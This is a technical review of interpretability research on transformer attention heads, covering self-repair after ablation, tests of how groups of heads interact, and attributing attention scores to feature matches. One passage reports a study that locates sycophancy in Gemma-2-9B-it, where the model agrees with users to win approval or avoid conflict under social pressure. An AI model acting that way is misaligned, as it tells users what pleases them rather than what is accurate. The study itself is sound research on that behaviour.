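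*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in this circuit to two negative heads, which aren't backup heads. They normally suppress names the model is already about to predict, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the outputs of whole attention layers instead of single heads, some later attention layers contributed more to the right answer, and late MLP layers suppressed it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model did this despite being trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and was one earlier explanation for why models learn backups.

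In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to individual heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

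Part of this is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the residual vector, so the final normalisation scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treated the figure as a rough guide. How often the scaling increases also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scaling increased 91 per cent of the time with activations from other text and 100 per cent of the time with zeros.

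### Repair or a standing opposition?

Rushing and Nanda also described a mechanism called anti-erasure, which needs no backup. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$, leaving a net effect of $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the other $0.7x$ counts as self-repair. Direct logit attribution gives the head a score of $x$ and ablation gives it $0.3x$. Both scores are correct, because the first measures the head's direct effect on the logit and the second measures its total effect, including the neuron's response.

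Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four open models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two "core" MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The team varied the core's signal by a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and found that an approximately straight line described most units:

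$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later units, 52 had a reliably negative slope $\gamma_r$, 16 had a reliably positive one, and 13 had no reliable slope. A unit with a negative slope counteracts the core's signal in the intact model, and does so less as the signal weakens. In Gemma-2-9B, one such unit went from lowering the correct verdict's lead by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. If a unit switched on only after a failure, its effect would stay flat and then rise.

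This also gives a way to compare different types of ablation. If a neuron's normal activation is $a$ and the midpoint between the two statements is $m$, setting the neuron to $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so $m = 2$. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. To remove the signal in both cases, an experimenter would have to set the neuron to 2 instead of zero.

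Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task, and most of their evidence concerns individual neurons and other small parts of layers. They also tested GPT-2 small's name-mover circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could examine followed the law, all with negative slopes. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups contributed more as more name movers were removed. The negative slopes also mean that the name movers already influence at least some "dormant" backups in the intact model. The other three heads may need a different explanation.

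Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. After a circuit that had reproduced most of the model's behaviour was deleted, a new search with EAP-IG found almost nothing in the remaining graph that could do the same. This is evidence against a second compact circuit, but the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many edges.

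### When single heads are enough

Circuit analysis is usually used only to determine whether a component belongs in the circuit, so it can tolerate large errors in the size of an effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that some components matter far more than others. If one head matters 50 times as much as its neighbours and later components make up for 70 per cent of its loss, it still scores 15 times as high as a neighbour whose loss isn't made up for. They also observed, though only anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be subject to this self-repair. Single-head tests suit these heads well, and they are among the best understood.

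Researchers also have good statistical reasons to ignore small effects. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If none of them affected some behaviour and the measurement errors were normally distributed, about three would score more than two standard errors above zero by chance. Replacement activations add to the noise. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect of an ablation varied substantially with the prompt that supplied the replacements. A map that included every small positive score would contain many heads that have no effect on the behaviour.

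A cut-off on effect size that excludes noise also excludes real effects of the same size. Suppose 100 heads each add 0.01 to a logit, and the standard error of each measurement is 0.02. No single head's effect can be distinguished from zero. If the effects add, removing all 100 heads together would lower the logit by 1.0, which would be clear even if the standard error of that measurement were 0.2.

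## Testing heads in groups

Group tests can expose effects too small to measure one head at a time. They can also show whether heads depend on each other or can replace each other, which removing one head at a time often doesn't show. But the result for even one pair is easy to misread, and a large model has far too many groups to test them all.

### Four measurements for two heads

To test whether heads $i$ and $j$ interact, an experimenter measures the model's loss with neither head working, with each one alone, and with both. Write $L(C)$ for the loss when, of all the heads under study, only those in the set $C$ are working. If the heads in $C$ are already on, the interaction between $i$ and $j$ is

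$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = L(C \cup \{i\}) + L(C \cup \{j\}) - L(C) - L(C \cup \{i,j\})$$

This is a second difference. It is positive (synergy) if adding both heads lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate reductions, and negative (redundancy) if adding both lowers it by less.

The table below shows two heads that each write 1, with three possible readers. A higher output is better here, so "damage" means how far the output falls below its value when both heads are working.

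| Reader | Output with neither, one and both | Interaction | Damage from each removal, added up | Damage from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $s$ | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AND, $\text{ReLU}(s-1)$ | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OR, $\min(s, 1)$ | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With the AND gate, removing either head destroys the output, so removing the other does no further damage. Synergy therefore makes the damage from removing both heads smaller than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, and redundancy makes it larger. GPT-2's name movers and their backups are redundant, and Gong and colleagues found that removing them all together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

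Some studies use "redundant" and "synergistic" the other way round. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested all 15 pairs of six heads in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. Removing both heads of one pair lowered the logit difference by 0.732, while the drops from removing each head alone added up to 2.244. The paper calls this pair strongly redundant, but by the second difference it is synergistic. Neither word describes the pair well, because removing at least one of the heads alone must have lowered the logit difference by 1.12 or more, and removing the other as well reversed part of that drop.

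### Three numbers for each head

An interaction can also change with the other heads that are on. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar and colleagues therefore look at how much a head helps in every possible context. The gain from adding head $i$ to the heads in $C$ is

$$G_i(C) = L(C) - L(C \cup \{i\})$$

They divide the head's largest gain into three parts:

$$U_i = \min_C G_i(C), \qquad R_i = G_i(\emptyset) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C G_i(C) - G_i(\emptyset)$$

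The unique part, $U_i$, is the head's smallest gain in any context. The redundant part, $R_i$, is how far the gain can fall below what the head achieves alone, and the synergistic part, $S_i$, is how far it can rise above that. Riedl and Rosas use the same three names for amounts of information, but the quantities here are changes in loss, and the unique part can be negative.

The ten heads that each write 0.1 have a different profile with each reader:

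| Reader | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $s$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold, $\text{ReLU}(s - 0.75)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Saturating, $\min(s, 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Aghilar and colleagues use three-way parity, which is 1 if an odd number of three random bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, to show what a single score per pair can miss. A model computes parity perfectly, and the experimenter removes a bit by replacing it with a random one. If any bit is missing, the model is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 1/2. With all three bits, the error is 0. Adding a bit therefore reduces the error only if the other two are already there, and then by 1/2, so each bit has the profile (0, 0, 1/2).

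Now take the interaction between bits 1 and 2. Without bit 3, all four losses are 1/2 and the interaction is 0. With bit 3, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} - 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A pair score has to turn these two values into one. Some standard scores, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, assign the whole effect to the group of three and give every pair 0. Others average over contexts. Aghilar and colleagues applied the averaging scores to the model's output instead of its loss and got 1/4 when the right answer was 1 and −1/4 when it was 0, so the sign depends on the right answer and not on whether the bits cooperate.

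Scoring the loss would fix the sign, since the average would always be 1/4. But a pair with an interaction of 1/4 in every context would get the same score, and a pair that cooperates in some contexts and overlaps in others could get 0. The theorem covers only this example, and an analyst who also computed scores for triples would find the missing effect. The three-part profile doesn't show how many partners a head needs, or which ones, because two-way parity gives each bit (0, 0, 1/2) too.

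### Ten known heads in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. Three were name movers, and four were S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name ("John" in the example about the store). The other three were an induction head, a previous-token head and a duplicate-token head, which detects that a name has appeared before. The team tested all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of ablated heads. For each combination, they replaced the output of each ablated head with its average and measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the other name's.

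The table shows six of the heads. "9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, and the gains are increases in the right name's lead.

| Head | Role | Gain with the other nine off | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.534 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.441 |
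| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 1.508 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 1.815 |

In single-head patching, heads 9.9 and 4.11 are nearly invisible and 10.0 looks slightly harmful, though the paper describes all three as nearly invisible. When tested with the right other heads, each of the three adds between 0.44 and 0.78. This makes sense for a name mover, which can't reliably copy the right name unless other heads have marked which one to avoid.

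The team recorded the strongest synergy and redundancy that each pair of heads showed in any context. The four pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head had the highest average synergy, 0.383, and a redundancy of 0.003. The previous-token head and the induction head, which work in sequence, scored 0.282 for synergy and 0 for redundancy. The duplicate-token head and the induction head scored 0 for synergy and 0.226 for redundancy, which suggests that they offer two routes to the same information.

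These pair scores need some caution. The paper's appendix gives 0.193 as the highest synergy minus redundancy for any pair, which is impossible if four pairs average 0.380. The text also describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but the three name movers scored higher on synergy (0.272) than on redundancy (0.165).

Taking the maximum over contexts also makes synergy easier to find. Each pair has 256 contexts, and one favourable context is enough for a high score. If a pair had no interaction, but each of the four measurements behind every value had an independent random error of 0.05, the error of each value would be 0.1. The largest of the 256 would typically be about 0.28. The redundancy score has the same bias.

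The label "redundant" can also be misleading for a single head. Head 9.6 has a redundant part of 1.368, but it adds only 0.153 when the other nine heads are off. If other heads merely made it unnecessary, its gain would fall to 0 and its redundant part would be 0.153. The remaining 1.214 comes from a context where the head does harm.

Earlier researchers had identified all ten heads, so the experiment tests only whether the method recovers a known structure. The results also depend on which heads are in the set. When the team extended the analysis to 26 heads, the gain of head 9.9 alone changed from −0.052 to −0.525. The gain of head 8.6 alone, one of the strongest in the smaller set, fell from 0.467 to 0.017, which placed it among the nearly invisible heads.

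### Removing larger groups

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah removed attention heads in groups of six and ten to study sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B-it, an open, instruction-tuned Google model. They gave the model personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and used about 950 situations with social pressure to agree. They set the heads' outputs to zero and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Then they divided the divergence from removing the whole group by the sum of the divergences from removing each of its heads individually.

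| Persona | Joint effect divided by sum, top six heads | Joint effect divided by sum, top ten heads | Top ten heads' effect compared with zeroing a full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.18 | 0.96 | 4.4% |
| Approval | 0.17 | 1.48 | 1.6% |
| Conflict avoidance | 0.24 | 1.27 | 1.7% |

With the warmth persona, removing all six top heads together changed the output about as much as removing one of them did on average. If the heads compensated for each other, removing all six should do more damage than the separate removals, as it did for the name movers in GPT-2. So the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the six heads, which it calls strongly redundant, compensate for each other.

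Two other explanations fit the low ratios better. The effect may depend on all six heads, so that removing any one does the full damage. The ratio would then be 1/6, or about 0.17. Or the heads may push the output in opposite directions. Suppose one head raises a logit by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.2. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the separate removals count as 0.09 and 0.04, but the joint removal counts as only 0.01. The ratio is about 0.08, even though the heads' effects on the logit add.

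Two heads in the study seem to have opposing effects. With the warmth persona, removing head 11 in layer 22 gave a divergence of 0.011, but removing it together with head 10 gave only 0.004. These figures come from separate tables whose totals don't match exactly, so the comparison is approximate.

The last column measures how much the next-token probabilities change, not whether the model still agrees with the user, so its low percentages don't show that the ten heads produce only 1.6 to 4.4 per cent of the model's sycophancy. Zeroing a full layer also disrupts much that is unrelated to agreement. And because the divergence grows faster than the change that causes it, a group that supplied 20 per cent of a shift in the logits might account for only about 4 per cent of the divergence. The figures suggest that no small set of heads dominates these layers, but they are weak evidence that sycophancy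 itself is spread over many heads.

Very large groups create a different problem, because a comparison group of the same size may have to share many of their heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads into communities and tests the one that contains a model's five strongest induction heads. In four models, removing the five heads and the rest of the community separately did far more total damage than removing the whole community at once, as expected if the two parts are steps in one process. But in Pythia-2.8B the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. A comparison group with the same number of heads in each layer had to share 222 heads with it, and removing that group destroyed 90.5 per cent of the effect. With so much overlap, the comparison can't show whether the community is special.

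*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* chooses its groups by ranking heads on synergy minus redundancy, both information-theoretic measures. Disturbing the top 25 per cent harmed performance much more than disturbing random heads or the most redundant ones. The ranking clearly picks out important heads, but the result could be the same if each head mattered a lot on its own and they didn't cooperate.

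### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a head's average gain over every order in which an experimenter could switch the heads on. In the ten-head example, each head gets a tenth of the reader's output, the same score EAP-IG gives it. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but they don't show whether the heads cooperated or overlapped.

Another way to compute the Shapley value is to give every group $B$ a dividend $d(B)$, the part of its joint effect that its smaller groups don't explain. Each head then receives an equal share of the dividend of every group it belongs to:

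$$\eta_i = \sum_{B \ni i} \frac{d(B)}{|B|}$$

One layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and therefore 4,096 groups. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, avoids computing them all by keeping only single heads and pairs:

$$\phi_i = d(\{i\}) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} d(\{i,j\})$$

This shortcut fails on three-way parity. The only nonzero dividend is 1/2, for the group of all three bits, so each bit should get 1/6, but the shortcut gives each one 0.

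Bouchaffra also computed dividends for groups of three heads, found that all were negative, and interpreted this as redundancy among the heads. But the dividends come from the entropy of the positions each head attends to most, measured on 500 maths problems, and don't measure any effect on the model's output. If a head's sequence of positions is different for every problem, its entropy is $\ln 500 = 6.215$, the highest value possible with 500 examples. Two such heads seem to predict each other perfectly, because one head's sequence identifies the problem and therefore the other's sequence. Their pair score is also 6.215, even if the heads are unrelated.

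Nearly all the pairs of heads in the first layer of BERT, an older language model, scored the maximum of 6.215. Any three heads whose pairs all score this maximum automatically get a triple score of −6.215. The scores therefore seem to reflect the small number of examples more than any redundancy in the heads.

The ranking still had some practical value. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing the same share at random raised it to about 38.0. When Bouchaffra removed 12 per cent or fewer, random removal sometimes did better. The ranking may work by finding heads that attend to much the same positions whatever the text, and finding those heads doesn't require a theory of how heads interact.

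### Too many groups to test

A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, about 178 million groups of three, and more than $10^{23}$ groups of ten. At ten runs per second, testing every pair once would take about 15 hours, and testing every group of three would take almost seven months. Testing all combinations would take even longer. The ten-head GPT-2 experiment took about 21 minutes on one processor for five sets of prompts. At the same speed, testing all combinations of 26 heads would take about six months for a single set.

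Testing all pairs is feasible, but even if none of them interacted, about 12,000 pairs would score more than two standard errors above zero by chance. Each interaction also combines four measurements, which doubles the standard error of a single measurement if their errors are independent. Aghilar and colleagues use the same conditions for all four, so much of the error cancels.

Most searches therefore start with a short list. Nguyen and colleagues screened heads individually before looking for sets whose removal improved a model, and they acknowledge that this can overlook useful combinations. Gong and colleagues' before-and-after comparison instead starts with heads already known to matter, such as the name movers. It captures a candidate's interactions with the whole removed set, including those that involve several heads at once, and needs only two measurements per candidate plus two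 shared ones. But its accuracy depends on which heads are removed. When the team removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their score for finding the backups fell from 0.94 to 0.40, slightly worse than random guessing.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) switch off random subsets of components, fit decision trees that predict the model's output from which components are on, and read the important interactions from the trees. This allowed them to remove more attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than a method that scores each head separately. The method relies on large interactions being accompanied by smaller ones among the same components. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in how models respond to words and image patches, but their evidence doesn't come from heads. Three-way parity is an exception to the pattern, because no single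 bit or pair of bits helps predict the result.

Even a perfect search for interactions would miss 100 heads that each add 0.01 to a logit, because their effects are additive and every second difference is zero. Switching off random subsets can still help, because every run provides evidence about all the heads. Suppose each run has a random error of 0.02 and switches off a random 5 per cent of 1,024 heads, of which only those 100 have any effect. After 10,000 runs, comparing the runs with and without each head would put the estimated effect of each of the 100 about seven standard errors above zero. Using the same 10,000 runs to remove one head at a time would put each estimate only about 1.6 standard errors above zero. A real model would give a less clear result, because interactions and self-repair would add variation between runs.

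## How many small feature matches add up to one attention pattern

Weak contributions can also add up inside a single head. A head's attention pattern is computed from a score for each token available to it, and each score is a sum of many products, most of which may be small. Removing these products one at a time can mislead an analyst in much the same way as removing heads one at a time.

### A score as a sum of matches

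Suppose a sparse autoencoder rewrites the residual stream at each position as a fixed bias vector $\beta$ plus a few active features. Feature $a$ has direction $d_a$, and its strength at position $i$ is $f_a(x_i)$. Write $M$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$ divided by the usual scaling constant. When the token at position $i$ (the query) scores the token at position $j$ (the key), the result is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_c f_a(x_i)\, f_c(x_j)\, d_a^\top M d_c \;+\; \sum_c f_c(x_j)\, \beta^\top M d_c \;+\; \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a^\top M \beta \;+\; \beta^\top M \beta$$

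*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this expansion. Each product in the double sum is a match between one query feature and one key feature. It is large only if both features are active and the head's weights connect them, and it can be negative. If 100 features are active at each position, each pair of tokens has 10,000 possible matches.

The last two terms don't depend on $j$, so they add the same amount to every key's score and the softmax cancels them. The second term does affect the pattern, because it gives certain tokens higher scores whatever the query is. In the many current models that use rotary position embeddings, $M$ depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the last two terms can also differ between keys. The autoencoder's reconstruction error adds further terms that no feature accounts for.

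An induction head shows why several matches are useful. Its QK circuit matches the current token with the token before the key. According to Anthropic, it can also match the previous token with the one two places before the key. Suppose each match adds 2 to the attention score. If the current token has occurred twice before, but only once after the same preceding token, the position with both matches gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much attention as the position with only one.

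### Twenty weak matches

Suppose one key has up to twenty matches with the query, each adding 0.2 to its score, while fifty other keys each score 0.

| Matches present | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 12.9% |
| 19 | 3.8 | 47.2% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 52.2% |

Together, the twenty matches raise the attention weight by 50 percentage points. Adding one match when there are no others raises it by only 0.4 points, and twenty times that is about 8, a sixth of the true effect. Removing one of the twenty lowers it by 5 points, and twenty times that is 100, double the true effect. Log-odds avoid this problem because each match adds exactly 0.2 to the logarithm of the key's odds, however many others are present.

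The weight also depends on the other keys. If one of the fifty also had a score of 4, the first key's weight would fall from 52 to 35 per cent. If there were 500 other keys with a score of 0 instead of fifty, it would be about 10 per cent. In both cases, the first key's matches would stay the same.

### Explaining why a head attended

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues turned this expansion into a practical method called QK attributions. It fills a gap in Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, whose nodes are features and whose edges show how strongly one feature influences another on a particular prompt. The researchers had treated attention patterns as constants to keep these influences linear, and had summed the contributions of all the heads along each edge, so the graphs didn't show which heads contributed to each edge or why those heads attended where they did.

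For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", which shows that the model copied the name but not how the model found it. Kamath and colleagues say this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

The new method first finds the heads responsible for an edge. If a source feature at position $j$ has strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature at position $i$ in the next layer has strength $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, head $h$ contributes

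$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

to the edge between them. This is simple because only one attention layer separates the two features. Across several layers, the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially, so the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. The drawback is that influences through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

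For the heads with large contributions, the researchers break the attention score into feature matches and sort them by size. In the "Sally" example, the heads seemed to combine a general tendency to attend to names with a more specific tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers tested this by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from "Sally" on the key side of these heads and letting the rest of the computation change in response. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

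This test required changing about 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When the team froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. Without the freezing, later heads probably start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, a kind of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues described.

Parallel matches are clearer with a longer name, as when the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads involved, a "Mary" feature on the query side matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt feature, are weak, so the two matches raise the same token's attention score independently. Kamath and colleagues also found several other matches that contribute.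 The example is good evidence that one score can combine several matches in a production model, but it doesn't show that many weak matches decide the outcome.

The same pair of features can have opposite effects in different heads. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set does so if they don't. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" therefore raises the attention scores of the first set and lowers those of the second, while pairing it with "red" does the reverse. Replacing some of the "yellow" signal with "red" in the queries of these heads flipped the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of one head could also flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Kamath and colleagues speculate that different heads check different aspects of whether a statement is correct.

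### What a list of matches leaves out

Sorting matches by size can hide the combined effect of the weak ones. In the earlier example, all twenty matches of 0.2 would rank below a single match of 1, although together they add four times as much. However, if 10,000 matches each contributed 0.04 with independent random signs, their sum would have a standard deviation of 4, so noise alone could produce a score as high as the one in the example. Deciding whether the small terms are signal or noise requires comparing their total across many prompts and competing keys.

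QK attributions explain individual scores, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores of all the keys compare. Kamath and colleagues could calculate the feature matches for every key, including negative matches, but had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered in this comparison, so a researcher had to look for them by hand.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found this kind of competition in GPT-2 small. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each head's output and used pairs of query and key features to try to predict when the autoencoder's features would be active. One first-layer feature, for example, responds to "then" when "If" has appeared earlier.

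Another feature responds to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. If the address contains "twitter", that word draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues call such words distractors. When they inserted distractors at the start of texts that normally activated a feature, its activation fell with each copy they added. Someone who looked only at texts where the feature was active could easily miss this, because distractors keep the feature inactive.

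They report that around 100 query–key pairs describe most features well, though later layers need more pairs and the fit is worse. Their rule predicts an active feature if any one of the pairs is present, so the pairs are alternatives, not weak matches that add up. They tested the rules only on each feature's strongest activations and on texts where its activation was zero. The results therefore provide little evidence about weak activations, where small matches adding up would be most likely to show.

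A head can also add up small amounts of attention across tokens. Friedman and colleagues found a feature whose activation tends to rise with the number of times "games" appears. A head could track that number by attending to the first token of the text by default and giving each "games" one ninth as much attention as that token. One occurrence would then receive 10 per cent of the attention, two would receive 18 per cent between them, and three would receive 25 per cent. Each occurrence has a low weight, but their total weight acts as a rough count.

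### Singular vectors as candidate features

The double sum has so many terms because it uses every feature in the dictionary. Singular value decomposition gives a much shorter sum. It writes any matrix as a weighted sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction, and the directions on each side are at right angles to one another. Applied to $W_Q^\top W_K$, it turns the score (without the scaling constant) into

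$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the singular vectors and $\sigma_k$ is the singular value. A head with 64-number queries and keys has at most 64 such terms. If each pair of singular vectors corresponded to one pair of features, researchers could read off what a head looks for without training a dictionary.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when this should happen. They assume that activations are sums of feature directions, and that a head should attend when particular pairs of features are present. In the simplest case the target score is 1 if feature $x_1$ is in the query and $y_1$ is in the key, and 0 otherwise. They prove that training then produces a matrix with a single nonzero singular value, whose singular vectors satisfy

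$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

Here $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the query and key features are spread through the space. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, both matrices are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors point exactly along $x_1$ and $y_1$. Another theorem shows that the alignment holds approximately when the spread is roughly even.

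Several feature pairs can align with singular vectors only if the features are nearly at right angles to each other, since singular vectors always are. Franco and colleagues tested this in a toy model that learned its features and an attention head together. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of varying importance, all 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors. The features had moved apart during training, apparently because this reduced interference when the model reconstructed them. In a separate test, they fixed the features and made their spread about as uneven as the most uneven spread they had estimated for GPT-2. The average cosine similarity with the singular vectors was still above 0.75, where 1 means perfect alignment.

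We don't know the true features of real language models, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends because of a few features, a few singular vectors should account for its score. They measured how far a key's score exceeded the average of the other keys' scores, which partly accounts for competition between keys. They then found the smallest number of terms whose sum reached that difference.

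In the heads of Pythia-160M's circuit for indirect object identification, the number of terms needed fell during training, and by the end one to four were typically enough. Counts were also low for most of the heads examined in GPT-2 small, over 128 prompts. Randomly rotating Pythia's singular vectors while keeping the singular values the same removed the effect, so a few large singular values can't explain it. In Pythia, some of the largest contributions came from vectors with the smallest singular values.

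These low counts don't rule out many weak matches adding up. If one term contributes 4 and ten others contribute −0.2 each, the total is 2. The count is 1 because the first term alone exceeds the total, even though the ten small terms together reduce it from 4 to 2. A single large term can also contain many matches. If twenty query features each have a small component along $u_k$, their contributions add up inside the factor $x_i^\top u_k$, and twenty matches of 0.2 can appear as one term of 4. This wouldn't happen under full alignment, because only one feature would point along $u_k$, but the tests on real models don't directly establish full alignment.

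The theory also mainly covers heads with enough dimensions for all the features they use. When the toy model's head had too few, some features shared singular vectors, though most singular vectors remained aligned. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) examined this shortage more closely in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They trained single heads to find an item by matching two hidden variables, then tried to recover the part of the head that each variable used.

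One method compares two sets of keys for the same queries. The sets differ in whether the keys match the query on the first variable, but they have the same value for the second. For each set, the method averages the product $qk^\top$ of the query and key vectors. Subtracting one average from the other leaves the interaction due to the first variable, and a singular value decomposition of the difference shows how many dimensions that interaction uses.

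The recovered numbers were right as long as the two variables together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. When they needed more, the head compressed them into overlapping directions. Most of the heads still reached 99 per cent accuracy, probably because the right key only has to score well above the others for softmax to select it. This is superposition inside one head, not attention superposition in the strict sense, which spreads a feature over several heads.

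Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In these models, the method can attribute part of a head's score to a chosen feature, such as a category of object, and measure how much remains unexplained. But someone has to choose the feature first, so an unexpected signal made of weak matches would stay in the unexplained part.

### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

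HeadVis, the tool Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, combines QK attributions with attention patterns from a wide range of text. The method gave very different results in three of their case studies.

The first is an early-layer head that previous work had linked to measuring line width. It attends from a newline to an earlier newline, but also between the parts of a split word, such as "ability" and "interpret", and between the parts of a year, such as "776" and "1" in 1776. Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and plotted the main directions of variation in its queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed distinct clusters in all three plots.

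Even for this readable head, the features in the attributions described what it responds to but not its exact limits. Its matches suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Polysemanticity like this doesn't require superposition, because a head, unlike a neuron, can write each behaviour along its own direction. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head also shares its behaviours with other heads. A partial test would be to build three heads, each performing one of the behaviours, and check whether their combined output matches the original head's.

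The second case is a mid-layer head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. QK attributions had shown that it matches a "correct answer" feature at one of the options with a feature for being about to answer. But none of its strongest activations on general text came from multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. In other texts, including a sentiment classification and a dialogue, it used entirely different features that followed a similar template, in which the key features marked some content as relevant and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce it.

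These key features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Many features seem to feed into a shared set of directions, rather than each having its own singular vector. Luger and colleagues think the head probably performs a single broad behaviour, but they have checked only a few examples and can't yet describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it.

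The third is a mid-layer head that tends not to attend to members of the same set. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was in another country. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities. The head's weights explain this, because they reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. In the residual stream, their vectors point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights transform them, the similarity is −0.47, while the similarity between a country and foreign cities is close to zero.

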